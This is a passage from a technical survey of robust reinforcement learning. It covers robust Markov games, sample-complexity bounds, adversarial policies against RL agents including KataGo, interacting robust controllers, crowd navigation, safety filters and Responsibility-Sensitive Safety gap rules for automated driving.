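The other players' policies are fixed in this equation, so a robust equilibrium protects a player against errors in the model as long as everyone else follows their equilibrium policies. If one of them deviates, the player may get less than $v_i$ even when the model is exactly right.

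Finding an equilibrium is also hard. Zhang and colleagues' Q-learning method has to solve for an equilibrium among all players at every update, and it converges only under restrictive conditions. For larger problems, they also give an actor-critic version in which a separate network plays Nature against each agent.

### Worst cases that contradict each other

Because each player has its own Nature, the players may plan for worst cases that can't both happen. Suppose two drivers race, one on wet-weather tyres and the other on dry-weather tyres. The first wins if it rains and the second if it doesn't, and the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.7. The first driver plans for a chance of 0.3 and the second for 0.7, so each counts on only a 30 percent chance of winning, although one of them must win. If the prize is worth 1, both would accept a settlement that pays each of them 0.4 and destroys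 the other 0.2. If both planned for the same chance of rain, at least one would expect 0.5 or more and refuse.

The race is zero-sum, but the players' worst-case values don't add up to zero or to any other constant. Roch and Wang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, point out that such games generally lose the saddle point that makes ordinary zero-sum games tractable:

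$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi_1,\pi_2,P)\;\neq\;\min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1}\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi_1,\pi_2,P).$$

The left side is the highest payoff player 1 can guarantee itself, and the right side is the lowest limit player 2 can guarantee on player 1's payoff. This problem doesn't affect RARL, where only the protagonist's worst case counts and Nature is on the adversary's side.

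Roch and Wang also show that an equilibrium may not exist when players care about their average reward per step, as the operator of a warehouse fleet might. They construct a three-state zero-sum game in which no pair of fixed policies is a robust equilibrium. When a player changes its policy, Nature can abruptly switch which group of states it traps the system in. An equilibrium does exist if the system can always get from any state to any other, and also under a somewhat weaker condition.

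A team can also suffer when its members plan for worst cases that cannot happen together. Suppose two robots run market stalls and share their income. The first sells ice cream, earning 10 in sunshine and nothing in rain. The second chooses between umbrellas, which earn nothing in sunshine and 6 in rain, and sandwiches, which earn 1 in sunshine and 2 in rain. Looking only at its own stall, the second robot picks sandwiches, because they earn at least 1, while umbrellas could earn nothing. But the team then earns only 2 in rain, whereas with umbrellas it would earn at least 6 in either weather.

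*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by having all agents evaluate their own actions under the same model, the one that is worst for the team when it takes its best robust joint action. Here that model is rain, in which the second robot prefers umbrellas. The usual worst-case guarantee then covers the team's return. The method requires that, for every model in the set, the agents' individually best actions also form the best joint action.

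### How much data a single learner needs

A designer who doesn't know the nominal model has to estimate it from samples. Most theory on this question assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner asks about. Suppose a task has $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lists the best bounds for robust games, including one that Laixi Shi and coauthors proved in 2024. For a single player and total-variation sets of radius $\rho$, their bound is about

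$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\Big\{H,\frac1\rho\Big\}$$

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms, for a policy whose worst-case return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

When $\rho$ is below $1/H$, the data requirement is $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$, which matches a known bound for ordinary learning. A larger radius reduces it. In a task of 100 steps, a learner with $\rho=0.1$ needs about a tenth as much data.

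This happens because a stronger Nature makes the states more alike in value. In every state, Nature can divert a share $\rho$ of the probability to the worst next state. The gap in value between the best and worst states is therefore at most 1, from the current reward, plus $1-\rho$ times the gap one step later. Applying this bound repeatedly shows that the gap never exceeds $1/\rho$, however long the task. When states differ less in value, errors in the estimated probabilities matter less. A stronger Nature therefore reduces the data needed, but it doesn't make the policy less conservative.

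According to Wang, earlier work by Shi and coauthors showed that robust learning with total-variation sets is never harder than ordinary learning, but can be considerably harder with chi-square sets, which limit $\sum_{s'}(p(s')-\hat p(s'))^2/\hat p(s')$. Suppose a disastrous next state has a nominal probability of 0.0001. Within a chi-square set of radius 1, this probability can rise to about 0.01, but if the nominal probability is 0, it stays at 0. Telling the two cases apart takes tens of thousands of samples, and the difference matters about a hundred times as much as in ordinary learning.

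Without a generative model, a learner can act only in the nominal system and may never visit the states to which Nature could send it. Lu and coauthors proved that efficient learning is then impossible without further assumptions, even with total-variation sets.

### How the requirement grows with the number of players

With several players, the transition probabilities depend on the joint action. Ten players with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions in every state. The method of Shi and coauthors estimates the transition probabilities for each joint action, so the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the number of players.

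In ordinary Markov games, researchers had already avoided this growth by settling for a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action at random and recommends to each player its part, and no player can gain on average by deciding beforehand to ignore the recommendations. In the robust version, no player can raise its worst-case return that way. A robust coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to compute than a robust Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient general algorithm is known even in two-player zero-sum games where only the rewards are uncertain.

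The ordinary algorithms let each player learn from single observed transitions, averaging over the other players' varying actions. Wang gives an example of why this fails with total-variation sets. Two joint actions are equally likely, one leading to a state worth 0 and the other to a state worth 1, and Nature may move half of the probability. The worst-case values are 0 and $\tfrac12$, which average to $\tfrac14$. But if the transitions are averaged first, each state has probability $\tfrac12$, and Nature can move all the probability to the state worth 0, giving a worst-case value of 0. The order of averaging and minimising therefore matters, and no calculation from a single observed transition gives the right answer on average for every transition distribution.

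Two groups avoided this problem in 2024 by changing the uncertainty set. Shi and coauthors, in a second paper, averaged over the other players' actions before applying the worst case. At the same radius, this is never less pessimistic for a single step than the reverse order, as in the example. Jiao and Li used contamination sets, in which Nature picks the next state with probability $\theta$ and the nominal model applies otherwise. The worst case is a fixed mixture, so the order of averaging makes no difference.

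Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, extended the averaged sets to very large state spaces by assuming that, from each player's point of view, expected rewards and nominal transitions are linear functions of $d$ known features. Wang then removed the exponential growth for the original sets too. His algorithm draws a batch of $n$ next states for the same joint action and computes every player's worst case from that batch. The average error is at most the spread of the state values divided by $2\sqrt n$, regardless of the number of states.

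The table gives the number of samples each method needs with a generative model, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Player $i$ has $A_i$ actions, and $A_*$ is the largest $A_i$. $D$ is $\min(H, 1/\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the smallest radius; for contamination, $1/\theta$ replaces $1/\rho$.

| Result | Uncertainty set | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and coauthors, first 2024 paper | Total variation, for each joint action | $SH^3D\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ |
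| Shi and coauthors, second 2024 paper | Total variation, after averaging over the others | $SH^6D\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Jiao and Li | Contamination, for each joint action | $SH^3D\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Gai and Shi | Total variation after averaging, linear features | $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Wang | Total variation, for each joint action | $SA_*H^5D^4/\varepsilon^4$ |

Wang's bound uses the largest action count instead of the product of all of them, so it doesn't grow exponentially with the number of players. However, it has higher powers of $H$, $D$ and $1/\varepsilon$. For a 20-step task with five actions per player, a radius of 0.1 and an accuracy of 1, it becomes smaller than the first bound in the table once there are ten players. At that point it is still about 160 billion samples per state. These are worst-case bounds, far from usable for planning data collection.

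For learners without a generative model, Gai and Shi prove a bound that also avoids exponential growth. However, their learner has to collect experience from harmful models inside the uncertainty set, and few designers can make a real system behave like those models on demand.

### Opponents that win by falling over

A robust equilibrium generally gives a player no guarantee against a counterpart that departs from it. Two-player zero-sum games with known rules are the exception, because a saddle-point policy there is safe against every opponent. Many programs for these games learn by self-play, training against current or earlier copies of themselves, and idealised forms of self-play converge to the saddle point. Researchers test how close real programs get by training new attackers against frozen copies of them, as Littman did with his soccer players.

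In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers against frozen policies, which they call victims, in physical games between simulated robots. The victims had learned by self-play for at least 680 million steps. The attackers trained for 20 million steps and could observe only the victims' actions, not their networks. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47 percent of the time, while the attacker won 86 percent of the time without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner then lost control of its movements.

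The attack depended on the runner observing the blocker's position. When the researchers hid that position, the runner won 99 percent of its games against the same attacker, but its win rate against the ordinary blocker fell from 53 to 22 percent. The protection is specific to this attacker, since another could learn to obstruct the runner physically. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 percent of the time in this game, so strange behaviour alone doesn't explain the attacker's success.

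The attacks were less reliable in sumo wrestling, where a player loses by falling over. One attacker knelt in the middle of the ring, and in 88 percent of games its victim fell over while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, attackers won 62 and 45 percent of games, less than the best ordinary opponents did.

Gleave and colleagues then retrained victims against their attackers. The retrained victims withstood those attackers, but new attackers trained the same way beat them. The new attackers physically interfered with the victims instead of confusing them, so retraining may have removed the original weakness.

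### Beating a superhuman Go program

Those victims were far from expert players, so their weaknesses might have come from poor general ability. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo searches possible continuations before each move, and it plays better with more search steps, called visits. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than any human.

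The attacker trained on games against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first attacker used 0.13 percent of KataGo's training computation and won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

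The researchers repeated the procedure against the patched program, using about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's training. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent until just before the capture. The attacker won 97.3 percent of games against unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits, and 72 percent of 50 games with 10 million visits. At the higher setting, a single move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

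The attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so a ranking by general strength can't predict who wins. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90 percent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier exploitation of these weaknesses. Ordinary opponents, even strong ones trying to win, had apparently not found them. A program can have a very low worst-case value that goes unnoticed in normal use until someone searches for a way to exploit it or learns one from someone who has.

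### Three defences and their attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the retrained KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a variant of the same strategy.

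Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For the second, they took turns training KataGo and an attacker for nine rounds, much as in RARL. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches. *Beyond the Board*, an article on the same research, adds a result for the December 2023 version at a higher search setting. The table also includes Wang and colleagues' results for May 2023.

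| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, May 2023 | Ring attack, further trained | 4,096 | 47% |
| | Same | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Retraining, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Same | 65,536 | 27% |
| | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Retraining, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
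| | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| | Same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack, further trained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position. All the other attacks in the table capture a ring of stones, and human players easily handle the differences in shape between them. The defended programs didn't learn the general idea, even from many examples.

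In the nine rounds, success against known attackers was poor evidence of robustness to new ones. After each round, the defender beat the attacker it had just trained against and all earlier ones, as long as it used some search. At 512 visits, the final defender still lost 81 percent of games to a separately trained attacker that had used less than 5 percent as much training computation. Its worst-case chance of winning at that setting is therefore at most 19 percent.

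The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits, and its progress then stalled. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make attacks take too much computation to find. The obstacle is the computation needed to find attacks to train on, which in the nine rounds was 18 times that used to train the defender. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for more efficient ways to generate varied attacks, training against populations of opponents, or letting the defender keep learning while under attack.

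The same pattern appears in robotics. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), software agents repeatedly revised attacks on a simulated humanoid robot and defences against them. Without a defence, 30 of 40 attack runs disrupted the robot's mission. With defences, the robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 runs against those disruptive attacks, and in only 14 of 30 runs against attacks that had not disrupted the undefended robot. It always reached its goal when there was a defence and no attack, so some defences seem to have caused harm by reacting to otherwise harmless interference.

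### Robustness in cooperative teams

In cooperative tasks too, robustness to one kind of disturbance is a poor predictor of robustness to another. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments on robot hands, groups of quadrotors, traffic lights and power grids. They trained teams without disturbances, using three standard algorithms including MADDPG, and then applied 13 kinds of disturbance to the agents' observations, their actions or the environment.

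Teams that cooperated well under normal conditions also tended to withstand mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew stronger. Training settings, such as learning rates and network design, affected results more than the choice of algorithm did in 9 of the 18 tasks. Picking the best settings for each task improved robustness by about 35 percent on average. Part of that gain comes from the selection, because the researchers chose the settings using the same measures they reported. Their robustness score is mostly an average over disturbances rather than the worst case.

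Teams that withstood disturbed actions often failed when their observations were disturbed, and vice versa. Li, Mao and colleagues call these kinds of disturbance uncorrelated, though their tests show only that the correlations are much weaker than between disturbances of the same kind. They found a similar divide between small disturbances to every agent and a large disturbance to one agent. They think this explains a known failure of M3DDPG, whose agents train against slight changes in everyone's actions but break down when a single agent behaves very differently. A designer who worries about one faulty vehicle in a fleet therefore has to train and test for that case directly.

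## Neighbours that react to the controller, 2010 to 2026

Most road users that an automated car meets are just trying to get somewhere and don't want to harm it, but they do react to it, for instance by cutting in when it leaves a large gap. A worst-case method can treat such a neighbour as part of a fixed environment or as an adversary, but neither fits well.

### Which guarantees survive adaptation

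Under rectangularity, the worst-case guarantee holds however a neighbour learns, provided its behaviour stays within the uncertainty set at every step. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to hidden causes. For example, a driver's mood isn't part of the controller's state, so the driver's behaviour seems to depend on the past. The paper suggests modelling such cases with an adversary whose choices may depend on the whole history.

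The narrow bridge example from the first section shows how loose such a guarantee can be. If the other driver might refuse to yield at any meeting, driving on has a worst case of 0, so the car always waits, even when other drivers nearly always yield.

A guarantee that assumes one fixed behaviour is tighter, but it can fail if the other system adapts. In the passing game, Grand-Clément's car met the same driver at every other step and could guarantee a return of 4.29 by remembering which side the driver had used. Suppose instead that the driver changes sides after any meeting where the two cars block each other. If the cars pass each other at the first meeting, neither changes sides and the controlled car earns 4.74. If they block each other, both change sides and block each other again at every later meeting, so the controlled car earns nothing. Its average return is 2.37, no better than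 if it picked a side at random each time.

Whether the neighbour stays inside the set therefore depends on what limits its behaviour. Tyre grip limits how hard a car can brake, whatever its driver has learned, but only habit limits how often a driver refuses to give way. That habit can change after a few months of meeting automated cars.

### When the policy changes the dynamics

*Optimistic Policy Learning Under Pessimistic Adversaries With Regret And Violation Guarantees* (2026) criticises existing robust methods for not modelling the strategic interaction between a controller and outside agents. Performative reinforcement learning, which the first section introduced, does represent the neighbour's reaction. Let $R(\pi;\pi')$ be the return of policy $\pi$ in an environment that has adjusted to policy $\pi'$. A stable policy $\pi_S$, which retraining leaves unchanged, and an optimal policy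 $\pi_O$ then satisfy

$$\pi_S\in\arg\max_\pi R(\pi;\pi_S),\qquad \pi_O\in\arg\max_\pi R(\pi;\pi).$$

Only the optimal policy takes account of how the environment will react to a change of policy.

The bridge shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that drivers yield with probability 0.3 to a car that always waits, and with probability 0.9 to one that always drives on. If the car drives on in a fraction $q$ of meetings, they yield with probability $0.3+0.6q$. As before, waiting earns 4 and driving on earns 10 if the other driver yields. After the drivers have adjusted, the average return is

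$$10q(0.3+0.6q)+4(1-q)=4-q+6q^2 .$$

Always waiting earns 4 and is stable, because driving on would earn only 3 among drivers who are used to a car that waits. Always driving on earns 9 and is also stable. A designer who starts with a waiting car and retrains on the data it collects will never find the better policy. Small experiments don't help, because the return drops below 4 as $q$ rises from 0 and exceeds 4 only when $q$ is greater than one sixth.

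Robust design can bring about the worst case it guards against. If the designer allows any yielding probability from 0.3 to 0.9, the max-min policy is for the car to wait. Other drivers then learn not to yield, and new data show a yielding probability of 0.3. This seems to confirm the most pessimistic assumption, although the car's own caution caused the drivers' behaviour.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to find the optimal policy. According to the paper, earlier work in this field sought only stable policies because optimal ones are much harder to find.

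How quickly the neighbours react also matters. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models an environment that depends on its previous dynamics as well as on the deployed policy. Suppose that drivers close a tenth of the gap between their current and eventual habits in each round. A car that switches from waiting to driving on earns 3 in the first round, 3.6 in the second and 4.1 in the third, rising towards 9. A designer who retrained after the first or second round would go back to waiting. The paper's algorithm combines data from several deployments, which suits environments that respond slowly.

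The designer doesn't need to know what the neighbours want, which *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) counts as an advantage over models that assign the follower a particular utility function. The paper also distinguishes the problem from ordinary non-stationary learning, where the environment may drift by a limited amount, independently of the policy.

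A designer could combine the two ideas by giving each policy its own uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}(\pi)$:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}(\pi)}R(\pi,P).$$

If the true yielding probability is within 0.1 of the prediction, always driving on earns 8 in the worst case and waiting still earns 4, so the car drives on. The difficulty is predicting how drivers will respond to a policy that no car has yet used.

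The "policy-conditioned" sets of Tirinzoni, Chen and colleagues, in *Policy-Conditioned Uncertainty Sets for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sound like this construction but solve another problem. Their sets depend on the policy $\tilde\pi$ that collected the data. The designer chooses features of a run, such as how often the car enters a dangerous zone, and keeps only those dynamics $\tau$ that would reproduce the observed averages:

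$$\Xi=\{\tau:\ \|\kappa_\phi(\tilde\pi,\tau)-\hat\kappa\|\le\beta\}.$$

Here $\kappa_\phi(\tilde\pi,\tau)$ is the expected total of the features $\phi$ over a run, $\hat\kappa$ is the observed average total, and $\beta$ is the permitted error.

Because the features cover whole runs, they can link different states. For the driver with two characters, a feature that counts both yielding at the bridge and pulling out promptly at the junction averages exactly 1 per run, however cautious the driver is. If the dynamics must match that average, the worst case for the car is the correct value of 1, rather than the 0.4 given by the rectangular set. Planning becomes harder, however, because the worst dynamics now depend on the history. Tirinzoni and colleagues handle this by adding a number to the state that tracks how probable the actions so far are under the new policy compared with the old one.

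However, the method uses the same $\tau$ to explain the old data and to predict the new policy's return. It therefore assumes that the neighbours will keep behaving as they did towards the old policy, and it offers no protection if they react to the change.

### Two robust controllers on one plant

Neighbours can also cause trouble without adapting, if each of them runs a robust controller. Take the cart from the section on H-infinity control and let two controllers push it:

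$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_{1,t}+u_{2,t},\qquad u_{1,t}=u_{2,t}=-Kx_t .$$

Each designer has built a controller for the cart alone and treats the other's push as a disturbance. Either controller by itself multiplies the state by $1-K$ at each step, but the two together multiply it by $1-2K$.

| $K$ | Worst-case gain of one controller alone | Factor per step, alone | Factor per step, together | Steps for a deviation to fall below 1%, together | Average total cost, together |
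|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.618 | 1.90 | 0.38 | −0.24 | 4 | 1.87 |
| 0.758 | 1.66 | 0.24 | −0.52 | 7 | 2.93 |
| 0.932 | 1.47 | 0.07 | −0.86 | 32 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | −1 | Never | Grows without limit |

The total cost is $x^2+u_1^2+u_2^2$ per step under white noise of variance 1. Further down the table, each controller is more robust alone, but the pair's margin shrinks. At $K=1$ each controller would cancel the whole deviation by itself, so together they overshoot by the full amount and the cart oscillates forever.

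The small-gain bound explains why the individual guarantees don't add up. A controller with worst-case gain $\sqrt{1+1/K^2}$ tolerates any neighbour whose gain is below

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+1/K^2}}=\frac{K}{\sqrt{1+K^2}} .$$

When the output $(x, u)$ has size $\sqrt{1+K^2}\,|x|$, the other controller pushes with a force of size $K|x|$, so its gain is $K/\sqrt{1+K^2}$, exactly at the limit. This holds for every $K$, because a more robust controller tolerates stronger neighbours but also pushes harder on them. The bound requires a gain strictly below the limit, so it never certifies a pair of identical copies.

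The test ignores the direction of the push, so a pair can fail it and still be stable, as in the first three rows of the table. If the neighbour applies a force $ax$, the cart is stable when

$$-(2-K)<a<K .$$

Raising $K$ from 0.618 to 1 increases the tolerance for neighbours that push the cart away from its target, from $a<0.618$ to $a<1$, but reduces the tolerance for neighbours that push it back, from $a>-1.38$ to $a>-1$. The second controller is a neighbour that pushes the cart back, with $a=-K$, so robust design reduces the tolerance that this pair needs.

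Adaptation would help here. If the two controllers take turns minimising their own average cost, $x^2+u_i^2$, given the other's current rule, both values of $K$ settle at about 0.36. The average total cost falls to 1.37, within 0.1 percent of the lowest possible. Each controller only has to respond to what the other actually does, without taking the other's costs into account.

Johnson (2019), in *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem*, describes a similar failure on the road. A reciprocal dance happens when two people in a corridor keep stepping to the same side. With vehicles, which can't stop at once, it can end in a collision. In Johnson's simulation, a human driver and a collision-avoidance system shared control of one car. The driver held the throttle fully open towards a stationary cyclist, while the system intervened whenever its model predicted danger.

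The system's simple motion model assumed only 90 percent of the car's peak braking, which should have left a safety margin, but the car alternated between braking and accelerating until it hit the cyclist. Assuming 80 percent of peak braking avoided the crash. A rule that tightened the car's limits as it neared the cyclist also avoided the crash, and it allowed higher speeds while the cyclist was far away. The trial covered only one straight-line scenario, but it shows that a slightly pessimistic model can fail when another controller keeps undoing the system's corrections.

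### The freezing robot problem

Crowds provide the best-known evidence that ignoring people's reactions can make a cautious controller useless. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) named the freezing robot problem, in which a planner facing a complex enough crowd classifies every way forward as unsafe and stops or makes needless detours.

People can cross crowds because they make room for one another. A planner that predicts each person separately leaves this out, so it can fail to find a path. Uncertainty appears to be one cause of the failure, because the region where each pedestrian might be grows with every second of prediction until the regions fill the room. But Trautman showed in his doctoral thesis that better prediction doesn't solve the problem. Even if the robot knows exactly where each person will walk, a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder leaves no gap,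 and the robot must go round them although they would have let it through.

The remedy is to predict all paths jointly, including the robot's own. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, start from a separate prediction $p(f_i)$ for each path $f_i$ and multiply these by a term that makes near-collisions unlikely:

$$p(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n)\;\propto\;\prod_{i<j}\prod_{\tau}\left(1-\alpha\,e^{-|f_i(\tau)-f_j(\tau)|/2h^2}\right)\prod_i p(f_i).$$

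The index $R$ stands for the robot, $h$ sets the safety distance, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. The robot finds the most probable set of paths and takes the next step along its own path. In that set, the robot and the people bend their paths around each other.

The researchers tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a robot had to cross six metres of floor among unscripted diners. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was getting out of the way, and such runs counted as unsafe. The non-cooperative planner, which predicted each person separately, was unsafe in 63 percent of 126 runs. The cooperative planner was unsafe in 28 percent of 89 runs, and a version that also modelled where people were heading, such as the pizza counter, was unsafe in 19 percent of 108. The non-cooperative planner often tried to creep along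 the walls, where its steering wasn't precise enough.

A fourth planner came closest to worst-case design. It drove straight towards the goal at the highest speed that kept the estimated risk of collision low. It was never unsafe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped and waited for the crowd to thin.

These results support modelling cooperation, with some reservations. An operator walked within a few metres of the robot, signs at the doors announced filming, and the robot wore a sun hat to make it noticeable, all of which may have encouraged people to make room. Above 0.8 people per square metre, the cooperative planners consistently failed as well. The method also gives no bound for a diner who doesn't move aside.

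A learned policy can avoid freezing in crowds denser than those it was trained in, at least in simulation. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a robot among 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in a 3-by-3-metre square and tested it with up to 21, or 2.33 per square metre. They compared it with ORCA, a standard geometric method that assumes each party will do its share to avoid a collision. With 11 pedestrians, the learned policy reached its goal without a collision in 96.2 percent of runs and ORCA in 95.2 percent. With 21, the figures were 86.4 and 74.8 percent, although ORCA was given every exact position and speed. ORCA also froze more often as the crowd grew, while the learned policy stood still less than 1 percent of the time.

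The learned policy reached its goal in more than 99 percent of runs, but in roughly one in eight runs of the densest test it hit a pedestrian on the way. The pedestrians followed a programmed rule. They reacted from moment to moment but couldn't learn that this robot keeps moving, so the test doesn't cover adaptation over weeks or months.

### Planning around a driver's response

Dorsa Sadigh and coauthors brought the same idea to driving in 2016. Their planner assumes the other driver will respond to the car's plan by maximising their own reward function, which the researchers estimated from recorded driving. The car then chooses the plan that works best given the driver's predicted response. In simulation, it merged in front of another car because it predicted that the driver would slow down. At a crossing, it edged backwards to encourage the other driver to go first.

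This is a Stackelberg game like the one Huang and colleagues used for adversarial training, except that the follower now has its own goal. If the follower is a driver who wants to avoid collisions, the controller can attempt manoeuvres that would be hopeless against the purely hostile driver in Huang and colleagues' merging task.

Relying on other drivers to avoid collisions is dangerous. If a planner predicts that a driver will brake, but the driver is looking at a phone, the car no longer has the space it needs to avoid a crash. The driver model can also become outdated as people get used to automated cars. A designer can reduce these risks by using the reaction model to choose efficient plans and a worst-case method to reject dangerous ones.

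### Worst-case training as a safety filter

A safety filter is a program that checks each action proposed by another policy and replaces it if it could lead to an unrecoverable situation. The designer can then make the task policy as aggressive as they like, and the worst case affects the choice of action only near danger.

The underlying game doesn't add up rewards, because an hour of safe driving doesn't compensate for one crash. Let $g(x)$ be a margin that is negative when the robot has failed, for instance by falling, and let $\ell(x)$ be non-negative when it has reached a safe resting state. The value of the game then satisfies

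$$V(x)=\max_u\min_w\,\min\Big\{g(x),\,\max\big\{\ell(x),\,V(f(x,u,w))\big\}\Big\}.$$

If $V(x)\ge0$, the controller can reach a resting state without failing first, for any disturbance within its limits. Exact methods solve such equations on a grid, which becomes impractical beyond five or six state variables.

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, used adversarial training to approximate the solution of a simpler version of the game, in which the robot only has to avoid failure. A fallback policy learns to keep the robot safe while an adversary learns to make it fail. Neither network comes with a guarantee, so the program treats the fallback policy as a suggestion and checks it during operation:

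1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The filter computes every state the robot could reach if it took this action and then followed the fallback policy, under all permitted disturbances.
3. If none of these states is a failure, the robot takes the action.
4. Otherwise it uses the fallback plan that passed the check at an earlier step.

Hsu and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compute the exact worst disturbance. Against that disturbance, the filtered car had no safety violations. The learned fallback policy without the check did have some, so adversarial training alone wasn't enough to prevent them.

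The check also restricts the controller more than necessary, because the filter has to overestimate the set of reachable states to be sure of covering every disturbance. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, report that such a filter overrode the task policy about five times as often as the least restrictive filter would have. They therefore replaced the reachable set with a single simulated match between the fallback policy and the trained adversary. If the fallback policy loses the match, the filter rejects the proposed action.

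Simulating one match takes little enough computation to be practical for a four-legged robot with 36 state variables and 12 control inputs. In physical experiments, the filter worked on two such robots while people tugged at them and on terrain that the simulator didn't contain. The filter relies on the idea that a strategy that beats the worst opponent beats all others. This reasoning applies only if the trained adversary is the worst opponent for that fallback policy, and the attacks on Go programs showed how easily training can miss such an opponent. The gameplay filter therefore gives up part of the ISAACS guarantee to handle larger systems and restrict the robot's movement less.

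Later work tries to train better adversaries and define safety more carefully. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that its training method converges to a local minimax solution if it starts close enough to one. The filter in *Winning a Won Game* (2026) also requires the robot to stay safe after reaching its target. In simulated tests, a four-legged robot had to jump a 25-centimetre gap while an adversary pushed its body with up to 30 newtons. A filter without the extra requirement often got the robot across but left it liable to fall on landing.

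*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) handles a neighbour with its own goals by separating safety from the task. In one of its examples, two robots compete to reach a touchdown line. Each robot first trains a safety filter against an opponent that tries only to make it fail, then learns to win with that filter in place. The task policy can then learn from an opponent that is trying to score.

If the filter has a guarantee, it holds however the neighbour adapts, as long as the neighbour's behaviour stays within the permitted disturbances. But a filter that allows for a hostile neighbour needs space, and in dense traffic there may be no state that is safe against a driver determined to cause a crash. Two cars with such filters could also bring each other to a halt at a junction. So in practice, designers have to exclude some physically possible behaviour from the disturbances the filter allows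 for.

### Reasonable worst cases on the road

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. It is a set of rules that keeps a car safe against the worst behaviour within stated limits. The simplest rule gives the distance to keep from a car ahead. The rule assumes that the car ahead brakes as hard as the limits allow. The automated car keeps accelerating during its response time $t_r$ and only then brakes. If both cars start at speed $v$, the required gap is

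$$d=vt_r+\tfrac12at_r^2+\frac{(v+at_r)^2}{2b}-\frac{v^2}{2b_{\text{front}}},$$

where $a$ is the acceleration during the response time, $b$ the automated car's braking and $b_{\text{front}}$ the hardest braking assumed of the car ahead.

At a speed of 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s² by the following car, the first three terms add up to about 65 metres. Only the last term depends on the car ahead. The final column of the table gives the resulting capacity of a lane full of such cars, each 5 metres long.

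| Assumed braking of the car ahead | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 15 m | 3,500 |
| 8 m/s² | 40 m | 1,600 |
| Instant stop | 65 m | 1,000 |

The car ahead can stop instantly if it hits something solid, but allowing for this reduces capacity by more than a third compared with the second assumption. The first assumption saves a lot of space but is dangerous, because many cars can brake harder than 4 m/s². If the automated car has left only 15 metres and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², they collide at a relative speed of about 12 m/s.

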